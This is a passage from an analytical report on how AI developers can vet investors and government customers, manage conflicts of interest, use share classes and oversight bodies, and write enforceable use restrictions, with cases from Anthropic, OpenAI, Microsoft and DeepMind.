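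That protection is also the main objection to government stakes in developers, because a government that loses money when it regulates a company has a reason to regulate it less. If it owns part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it also gains from restricting Anthropic. Equal stakes in every large developer would remove the favouritism but not the reason for leniency.

Holding 5% of the votes would add little to the power a government already has over a developer. Information rights would add more, since officials could learn about a model, or about plans to resist a demand, months earlier than they do now. A developer considering such an offer should at least ask that the shares carry no votes or special access to information, and that they be held by an agency with no role in AI regulation or procurement.

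### What to check before signing

Before it bids, the developer should decide which of its limits are fixed. Anthropic did this fairly well. It gave up most of its restrictions and could explain why it kept the other two. It helps to record whether each limit rests on a principle or on the model's current reliability. If a limit rests on reliability, the developer can tell the customer which test results would end it, so that both sides have a goal to work towards instead of a standoff.

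The developer then needs to know who will interpret the limits. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are vague enough that both sides could sign the same words and mean different things. During negotiations, the developer could ask the buyer about specific cases, such as the ship under attack and the 10 million profiles, and write down the answers. If the buyer won't discuss them, the two sides will probably have this argument later, in the middle of an operation.

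The developer's lawyers should also list every power the government could use against it, including those that work through suppliers, investors and other customers, and check whether an open, honest refusal could trigger each one. Before 2026 most lawyers would probably have said that a supply-chain law aimed at saboteurs could not apply to a contract term. Published policy offers limited protection. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes how the Department went from a coherent published strategy for acquiring rights in military AI to "threats and punitive measures".

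The last check is to estimate what losing the government's goodwill would cost the developer. Suppose a contract brings in $200 million at a 60% margin, or $120 million of profit. Suppose also that a serious dispute with the government would cost the developer $3 billion of other revenue at the same margin, or $1.8 billion of profit. The developer would then lose money on average if the contract raised the chance of such a dispute by more than about 7 percentage points. If the developer would abandon the limit in dispute to avoid that loss, it should count this as a downside of the contract.

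Turning down the contract doesn't make a developer safe. The June order didn't depend on Anthropic selling anything to the government, and a developer that never works with the military may have fewer officials willing to defend it. The developer can control how much of its other business would be at risk in a dispute, and whether it has enough cash to keep operating while the courts decide. Anthropic waited four weeks for its first court order and six months for a final ruling from either court.

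## Who decides inside the developer, and whose interests conflict

A developer can trace an investor's owners, read every clause of the contract and still approve a bad deal if everyone who judges it would profit from approving it. Suppose an energy company offers a developer $400 million a year. The head of sales earns 0.5% of the first year's revenue, or $2 million. If news of the deal raises the developer's value by 2%, an engineer with $3 million of the developer's shares gains $60,000, and a chief executive with $5 billion of shares gains $100 million. The head of product also owns $10 million of shares in the energy company.

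The head of product has a conflict of interest because they should judge a deal for the developer but also stand to gain or lose by it elsewhere. The usual remedy is recusal, or stepping out of the decision. Recusal doesn't work for shares in the developer itself, because nearly everyone there owns some and almost nobody would be left to decide. Those shares also give staff a reason to want profit even where it conflicts with the developer's public purpose. A developer therefore needs recusal for outside interests, and some decision-makers who own no shares in it.

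### A procedure for approving deals

1. **Disclosure.** Before talks begin, everyone who will negotiate, review or vote on the deal lists their interests in the other party, its rivals and its main suppliers. The list covers shares, jobs, board seats, expected donations and close relatives' interests.
2. **Recusal.** The head of product leaves the talks, receives no papers about them and doesn't brief the colleagues who take over.
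3. **A reviewer outside sales.** This person runs the checks on ownership, rights, dependence and end use, and can hold up the contract. The reviewer earns the same whether or not the deal closes and doesn't report to the head of sales.
4. **Escalation.** Deals above a set size go to the board. If the limit is $300 million a year, a customer could avoid it with two contracts of $200 million, so the developer adds up all its deals with the same beneficial owner. Any deal that gives the other party a say over model releases goes to the board whatever its size.
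5. **A written record.** Before anyone signs, the developer writes down who decided, who objected and why the objection did or didn't change the terms.

The third and fifth steps resemble a proposal in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) for important decisions about AI in general. Under the proposal, a named person owns each decision, and someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approving it challenges it before it is made. If an objection is recorded only after the decision, the record doesn't show that the objection could have changed anything.

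They also suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge. A developer might report that it reviewed 40 large deals in a year, changed the terms of six and refused one. If all 40 went through unchanged, the reviewer might have little power, or the sales team might have learned to bring only safe deals. Outsiders couldn't tell which, but the board could read the records to find out.

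The procedure is untested for deals with investors and customers, and deadlines could easily undermine it. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that ethics reviews can stay formally in place while losing their influence, partly because faster schedules leave too little time for them. Frimpong worked from public documents and reports, which rarely show how particular decisions were made, so this is more a plausible account than a measurement. Still, short deadlines do occur. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his contract clause. A reviewer who normally needs three weeks should have an agreed shorter version of the checks ready for such deadlines.

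### Conflicts at OpenAI

OpenAI followed much of this procedure in May 2024, when it agreed a partnership with the discussion site Reddit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, owned Reddit shares. OpenAI disclosed this in its announcement and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent board had approved it. The board's approval was the more important safeguard, because the chief operating officer worked for Altman and knew that he owned part of Reddit.

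Altman also reportedly stayed out of talks that year about buying electricity from Helion, a fusion company he chaired and had invested in. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended Altman as open about his investments. Taylor also has a conflict to manage because he co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service AI and uses OpenAI's models. He has said he recuses himself where the two companies' interests overlap. Another director, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose Poe app sells access to models from OpenAI and its competitors.

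Taylor can easily leave the room when the board discusses a contract with Sierra. What he should do is less clear when the board discusses the price of OpenAI's models or whether OpenAI should sell its own customer-service software, because these decisions affect Sierra but aren't deals with it. If Taylor and D'Angelo stepped out of every such discussion, the board would hold them without two members who know a lot about selling AI.

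Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, decided in March 2023 to leave OpenAI's board. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts between OpenAI and the AI companies that he and Greylock were backing. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building its own models, and was a director of Microsoft. He sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI when Microsoft announced its third investment in OpenAI in January 2023.

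Hoffman's choice suggests a rough rule. A director with a conflict in two of the year's 50 big decisions can sit out those two, but one with a conflict in 20 should probably leave the board.

### Investors that compete with the developer

An investor can have its own conflict of interest. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the public offering, and Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. Suppose both companies want a customer whose contract would add $1 billion to the winner's value. Google would gain the full $1 billion by winning the contract, but only about $134 million through its stake if Anthropic won. In that case, Google would also earn something from renting Anthropic the computing power to serve the customer, but it would usually still prefer to win the contract itself.

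Google's interests do match Anthropic's when the alternative is a win for OpenAI, so the developer has to ask for each decision whether the investor is acting mainly as an owner or as a rival. It shouldn't take a competing investor's advice on which customers to pursue, and it should keep that investor's representatives out of discussions of prices, unreleased models and contracts with other cloud companies.

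### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Recusal rules don't solve the wider problem that the people deciding may own shares in the developer itself. Anthropic's answer is to let people without such shares choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation doesn't make directors accountable to the public, a gap that the trust is meant to help fill.

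Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors through its special Class T share, though Zinner notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, enough to fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if no majority of them agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A shareholders back it by 70 to 30, the founders' 50.1% also divides 70 to 30 and the merger passes. A fund with a large block of Class A shares therefore has most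 influence when the founders are divided. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

The trust has room for five trustees and currently has four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank
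- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

The four trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. That is a fair description of these four, but it may be less of a weakness when vetting investors and customers, because people who know finance and national security are well placed to judge a sovereign wealth fund or a defence contract.

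A trustee who owns no shares can still have a conflict of interest. Each founder has about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together the seven founders may give away about $110 billion. A trustee who runs a charity could have reason to stay on good terms with them, much as a developer has reason to please a fund that may invest again. There is no sign that this has affected any trustee, but the possibility is why the disclosure step above includes expected donations.

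The founders' pledges reduce their conflicts of interest but don't eliminate them. A deal that raises Anthropic's value by 1% adds about $200 million to each founder's holding, of which the founder would keep about $40 million after honoring the pledge.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and, according to Anthropic, vote only on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. The founders and employees would therefore presumably overrule the trust by voting jointly to change its rights, the founders with Class F shares and the employees with Class E.

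Requiring both groups to agree makes an impulsive change harder. But many employees also own shares whose value rises with Anthropic's profits, so both groups that can overrule the disinterested trustees have money at stake. If the trust tried to stop a deal that would make most of the staff richer, the employees' vote would do little to protect the trust.

Outside investors used to have a similar power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything they disliked. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says that before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power it calls a "kill switch". If Mowshowitz is right, this power has largely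 passed from investors to insiders. That helps protect the trust against a powerful investor, but not against insiders who want the deal.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger, at least formally. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove any of them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter add that the Foundation can veto changes to the company's stated purpose, some major transactions and some sales of important assets.

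When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The weakness is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. In December 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The attorneys general require the committee's chair to stay off the company's board. Paul Christiano, one of the Anthropic trust's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker,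 2026), he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

OpenAI says the overlap helps its mission and commercial success advance together and avoids fragmented governance. It also lets the Foundation's directors hear about a deal as soon as the company's directors do. But seven people who approve a contract as company directors are unlikely to veto it as Foundation directors. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 terms are stronger than earlier proposals, but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

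Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation also has a financial interest. It received 26% of the company in the restructuring, worth about $130 billion at the time, and its directors decide which causes the money supports. A profitable deal gives them more to spend on those causes. That motive is more admirable than personal gain, but it still gives them a reason to approve the deal.

### Whether either body could stop a deal

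A cloud company might offer a developer $50 billion of computing power on the condition that every new model launches on its cloud first, with no exception for limited safety testing.

At Anthropic, the trust would have no vote on the contract. Popular AI reports that the October filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees might not hear of the offer in time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account of the trust's design from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, mentions advance notice of certain key board actions. Fried and Reiter found that the charter in force before the offering gave only five days' notice of certain major transactions.

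Four of the seven directors could refuse the contract if it came before the board. In April 2026 the four directors chosen by the trust were Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and three outsiders: Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan. If both Amodeis wanted the deal, the three outsiders would need one more vote to block it. The trust could also replace a director, but that is a drastic way to object to one contract, and hard to do in five days.

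The board might not see the contract at all. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to refer even the release of a dangerous model to the board. A written rule that deals above a certain size must go to the board would settle the question for contracts.

At OpenAI, the Foundation's veto might not cover the offer, because buying computing power is neither a sale of assets nor a change of purpose, though it might count as a major transaction. The safety committee has a better option, which is to object that the launch condition prevents careful testing and halt a release until the company changes the terms. Fried and Reiter report that the attorneys general treat all the committee's actions and decisions as safety and security issues, so once the committee acted, the company's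 directors would seemingly have to set profit aside. The committee would find it harder to act against a contract that threatened OpenAI's independence without affecting safety.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the board | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Appoints and can remove all directors |
| Power over a contract | None directly | Veto over some major transactions; its committee can halt releases |
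| What it learns | Notice of some major actions, five days ahead under the old charter | Almost everything the company's board hears |
| Financial interest | None | 26% of the company in October 2025 |
| Publicly known refusals of a deal | None | None |

The last row doesn't prove that either body is weak, since a company may quietly drop a plan it expects them to refuse. But Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it. Both developers could run a rehearsal in which the trustees or the committee review a fictional contract while an observer checks whether they receive the papers in time and know whom to call.

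### Critics, and the case for founder control

The nearest thing to a real test is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, a longer-lasting arrangement than the renewal the board had refused.

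Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the old OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman. They argue that guardians who answer to nobody can harm investors and defeat their own mission. They count only three companies with such guardians, so they have few cases to generalize from. Still, a body that refuses a deal needs some way to make the refusal last, such as control of the licence, the money or the votes needed to reverse it.

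Fried thinks the kill switch made Anthropic's design more workable, because trustees who fear dismissal will not go too far. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly dislike a plan. That is reassuring for investors but a problem for a developer worried about their power.

Other scholars fear that such bodies will do too little. Fried and Reiter cite work that calls employees with shares "superstakeholders", because they care more about profit than about the mission. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. OpenAI already has one, and its example suggests that such committees would need the right to read large contracts as well as safety reports.

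Founder control is meant to deal with outside pressure more directly. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were intended to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. They should do that well, since no investor could buy enough Class A shares to threaten to replace a chief executive who delays a model. Without such protection, impatient shareholders could choose the three directors who serve alongside the trust's four.

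The arrangement is fairly common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, and that technology companies with such structures have earned investors higher returns over their first three years than those without. Those returns give investors a reason to accept founder control, but they aren't evidence that founders protect a public mission.

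The Class F share does not protect the company from a supplier that can withhold chips or a customer that can leave. It also concentrates power in the people who negotiate the largest deals and gain from them. If the founders want a risky contract, the people best placed to object are directors who own no shares and don't work at the company. Anthropic could give those directors a separate vote on any deal above a set size, and send the trustees the reviewer's report a month before the vote instead of five days.

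## Writing limits into the deal and checking that they hold

Directors who find a deal too risky can ask for different terms instead of refusing it. These can deny an investor a vote or a seat in board meetings, or let the developer cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Such terms can't make the investor or customer easier to replace, and they do little good if the developer never learns of a breach.

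### Limits on investors

| Term | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Choosing directors or voting on a merger | Refusing to invest again |
| Ownership cap | Gradually building up a dominant stake | Influence as a supplier or customer |
| No board or observer seat | Hearing about decisions before they are final | Private calls to the chief executive |
| Limits on information | The investor's AI team reading the developer's plans | What the investor learns by selling the developer's products |
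| Limits on resale | An unvetted owner getting the shares | Private deals to pass on the profits |

A developer can't see what happens to a document inside an investor's offices, so leaving release plans out of reports to the investor is safer than relying on a promise that only the investment team will read them.

Resale limits are also hard to police. In its guidance on unauthorised share sales, Anthropic bars special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a single investment) from acquiring its stock and treats any transfer to one as void. It also warns that funds offering indirect access are probably trying to get around its rules. For example, a registered shareholder could keep the shares but sell someone else the right to any profit on them, and the developer's share register would not change.

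Another option is a proxy, which lets an investor keep its shares while someone else votes them. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among Anthropic's exhibits that give its chief executive the votes of two charitable shareholders. A developer could ask a state fund for the same kind of proxy, though this would give the chief executive more power.

### When Class N shares become voting shares

Anthropic's Class N shares show how a non-voting term works. In November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC company bought about 313 million of them at $83 each, the same price the public paid, according to Anthropic. All seven supply Anthropic or its chip makers, and the purchase gave none of them a vote on Anthropic's directors.

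Class N and Class A shares have the same rights except for voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. So a cloud company can't get votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but a pension fund that buys those shares can vote them.

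So a Class N holder can't vote, but it can choose who gets the votes when it sells its shares. If Amazon sold 500 million shares, about a quarter of its holding, to one fund, that fund would have roughly 5% of the Class A votes. It would have about 2.5% of the total vote on general matters, because the founders hold 50.1%, but it would have more influence if the founders disagreed.

A developer could reduce this risk by requiring its consent before a strategic investor sells a large block to a single buyer. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the shares sold to the seven companies have no lock-up (a promise not to sell for a set period). The shares are restricted securities, though, so US law limits how the companies can resell them.

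### Amazon's 12% cap

Amazon's $6.2 billion of loans to Anthropic are convertible notes, which can turn into about 1.84 billion Class N shares at roughly $3.37 a share. At the offering price, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion.

The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. Notes covering about 293 million shares converted at the offering. Those covering the other 1.55 billion shares became new notes that convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash whatever is left when the notes fall due.

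Yet Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The most likely explanation is that the cap uses a different share count. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding, but they would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which might include shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. A developer negotiating a cap should therefore specify which shares count towards the total.

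The cap also has little effect on how much Amazon gains from Anthropic's success. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic. While they remain notes, each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price still adds about $1.55 billion to the value of the shares they would convert into.

Amazon has a strong reason to sell shares to make room under the cap. It lent about $5.2 billion through the remaining notes, but the shares they could convert into were worth $128 billion at the offering price. If Amazon sold 200 million shares, it could convert notes into roughly 200 million more and hold about as many as before, while the buyers would receive voting shares. Over several years, a cap on what Amazon holds at any one time could therefore increase the number of votes held by others.

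Cape Fear Advisors quotes the prospectus as saying that "Amazon has elected not to waive" the cap. If Amazon alone can waive it, Anthropic can't rely on it in a dispute. Only the developer should be able to waive a cap meant to protect the developer.

Google's latest purchase had an ownership threshold too. According to EconoTimes, any money that would have taken Google over the threshold was to go into a note instead of shares. Google bought the full $10 billion in shares.

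Neither the share class nor the cap reduces Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, which still supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and sells Claude to Amazon's cloud customers. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warnings that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, and that selling Claude gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". An information limit in the shareholders' agreement wouldn't cover what Amazon learns by selling Claude. Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

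### Limits on customers

A use restriction has to be specific enough that both sides would notice a breach. The phone company in the earlier example could promise not to conduct "mass surveillance" and still argue that labelling every call by topic was ordinary business analysis. It would have much more trouble defending that labelling if the contract allowed the model to process only conversations that subscribers had started with customer support.

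An audit right lets the developer check that the customer is keeping to the limits. Customers with secrets will resist letting a supplier read their files, but they may agree to share monthly totals and let an independent auditor inspect samples. The contract should set a deadline for giving the auditor access, because a customer that can delay an inspection by three months has time to move the work elsewhere.

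Suspension is the most useful remedy in practice because it is quick and reversible. A good clause lets the developer suspend a single project within a day on reasonable suspicion and gives the customer perhaps ten days to explain. If the customer is a hospital, the clause should also list the services that must keep running, since a sudden cut-off could hurt patients.

A developer that needs a customer's revenue will hesitate to terminate the contract. If the customer runs the model on its own machines, as the Pentagon does, the developer may also be unable to switch it off.

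### Microsoft's inquiry into an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows how these terms work with a secretive customer. On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises their findings. The unit began storing calls on Azure in 2022 because it lacked the capacity to keep an entire population's calls itself. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

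Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that year. In May it said that, based on everything it knew, it had kept its human-rights commitments. It opened a second review after the August reports.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but the company lacked a way to see a breach. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff that the company had not opened any of the ministry's files because it respects its customers' privacy. Instead, reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the press reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

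On September 25 Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes the evidence as preliminary. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Amnesty International, Microsoft confirmed that it still supplied the ministry with other products, some for security and military purposes.

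By the time Microsoft acted, 50 days after the August article, it may have been too late to affect the recordings. The unit seems to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to a later Guardian report quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. They had a reason to play down the damage, but their account is consistent with the data having already been moved.

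Microsoft deserves some credit for acting against a government customer on incomplete evidence. But the surveillance had apparently been going on for about three years, and journalists found it, with help from sources who knew things Microsoft couldn't see. Smith thanked the Guardian for this. Microsoft's privacy rule is reasonable, because few businesses would trust a cloud company that read their files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. However, Microsoft made too little use of the information it already had. Its records of storage and AI use presumably existed before August, and a monthly check might have led it to ask why a military customer needed so much space.

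An AI developer that hosts its own model can often see more than Microsoft could, because prompts and answers pass through its servers. It loses that advantage if it agrees to keep no logs.

Berger asks how far a supplier's responsibility extends. If Microsoft objected to the surveillance programme itself, and not just to its use of Azure, he asks whether it should also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel. He also warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies that can cut them off without notice. A developer can partly address both concerns by stating in the contract which products the restriction covers and what would lead to a suspension.

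### DeepMind's conditions for its sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price at around $500 million and reported that the deal required Google to create an ethics board. Facebook had reportedly wanted to buy DeepMind too, so its founders were in a good position to ask for terms.

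The board was meant to keep Google from abusing the technology. Three years later, according to The Guardian, DeepMind still refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The public learned of the board only through a leak to the press, and senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that it existed. The board may have met in private, but outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping its promise.

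The other condition concerned military use. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, says that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis sold the company on condition that Google would not make the kind of military deal it has since signed. The commentary says that deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for essentially whatever it wants, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the deal and then resigned. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes of wanting "AI ethics commitments to hold under pressure."

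Both accounts come from critics, and it is impossible to tell whether Google broke the 2014 condition without its exact wording. The condition may have had an end date or covered only what DeepMind had built. After Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, it would have been hard to say which models were DeepMind's. Google's own ban on weapons work didn't make up for these possible limits, because Google was free to drop the ban and has done so.

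The basic problem was that, once the sale closed, Google owned DeepMind, the company with the most reason to hold Google to the conditions. DeepMind was also expensive to run, losing £477 million in 2019, and needed an owner willing to cover its losses. Founders who want such a promise to last should publish it, name the people who will judge whether the buyer has kept it, and give the right to sue to a party the buyer doesn't own, such as a charity.

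### When to check again

A developer should look at a large customer's usage every month, its ownership and share of revenue every quarter, and the whole relationship once a year. Some events shouldn't wait for the next date:

| Trigger | How the developer would know | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Change of owner | The contract requires notice within ten days | Ownership, sanctions lists and aims |
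| New use | Monthly totals change sharply, or a new department opens accounts | End use and who could be harmed |
| Larger share of revenue | The customer passes 5%, 10% or 20% | Months of cash left and time to replace |
| Request for an exception | Staff log every request, including refused ones | Whether the exceptions add up to a new use |
| Change of government | An election, a coup or a new minister | Legal powers, human-rights record and planned uses |

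A developer can easily miss the revenue trigger because growth in a customer's spending is usually good news. Suppose a customer provides 10% of a developer's revenue and increases its spending by 5% a month, while revenue from all other customers grows by 2% a month. The customer's share is only 10.3% after one month, but even without an unusually large contract it reaches about 18% after two years.

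Exceptions build up in a similar way. A ministry might ask for longer conversations in March, fewer refusals in May and a private copy of the model in July. Each request may have a good explanation on its own, so one person should review them together.

A new policy can matter as much as a new government. About six months after Anthropic signed its agreement, and under the same president, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts.

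The contract should say what happens when a trigger occurs. If a customer's new owner turns out to be an ally of a sanctioned state, the developer needs the right to pause the service while it investigates. Without that right, the developer would have to keep serving the customer even after learning about the problem.

### An invented deal

A fictional developer worth $76 billion has $10 billion in yearly revenue. A state fund offers it $4 billion for 5% of the company. The fund's government also wants to spend $500 million a year for five years on a model for its interior ministry. The fund will pay half of its investment only if that contract is still running after a year.

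The reviewer traces the fund to the head of state's office and finds no sanctioned owners. The interior ministry handles passports and residence permits but also runs the police. After six weeks of talks, the terms look like this:

| Subject | As offered | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4 billion for 5% | $4 billion for 5.5% |
| Votes | One per share | None, until a sale the developer approves |
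| Further purchases | Up to 15% | Cap of 6%, counting convertible notes and all bodies the state controls |
| Waiving the cap | Fund's choice | Developer's choice |
| Board | Observer seat | No seat |
| Information | Monthly revenue and release plans | Half-yearly accounts |
| Payment | $2 billion now, $2 billion in a year if the contract is running | All $4 billion at closing |
| Government's use | "Any lawful use" | Passport, permit and translation work only |
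| Where the model runs | The ministry's servers | The developer's servers, outside the country |
| Checks | None | Monthly totals and an independent auditor |
| Suspension | After 180 days' notice | Within 24 hours, one project at a time |

The protections cost money. The fund wants a lower price for shares with fewer rights, and the extra half a percentage point is worth about $400 million to existing shareholders at the original valuation. The ministry also drops a plan to use the model in police stations, which could have brought in more revenue later.

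In return, the developer can enforce its rules at a lower cost. Suppose that at the end of the first year, the auditor finds the police searching permit applications for government critics. Under the original terms, if the developer cut the police off and the ministry cancelled in response, the developer would lose the second $2 billion of funding and four years of profit from the contract, about $1.2 billion at a 60% margin. Under the revised terms, it already has all the funding, so only the profit is at risk.

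The police could still copy permit records out of the approved system and search them with another company's model. The auditor sees only samples and might miss a small project. If the developer does well, the fund will also make its government richer, and no clause in the table prevents that.

The head of state's office controls both the fund and the ministry. Although the contracts are now separate, officials can still hint that the fund won't invest again if the developer suspends the police. The developer should therefore budget for next year as if the fund will invest nothing more and the ministry will leave. If it can't pay its bills on those assumptions, the board should ask for a smaller deal or turn this one down.
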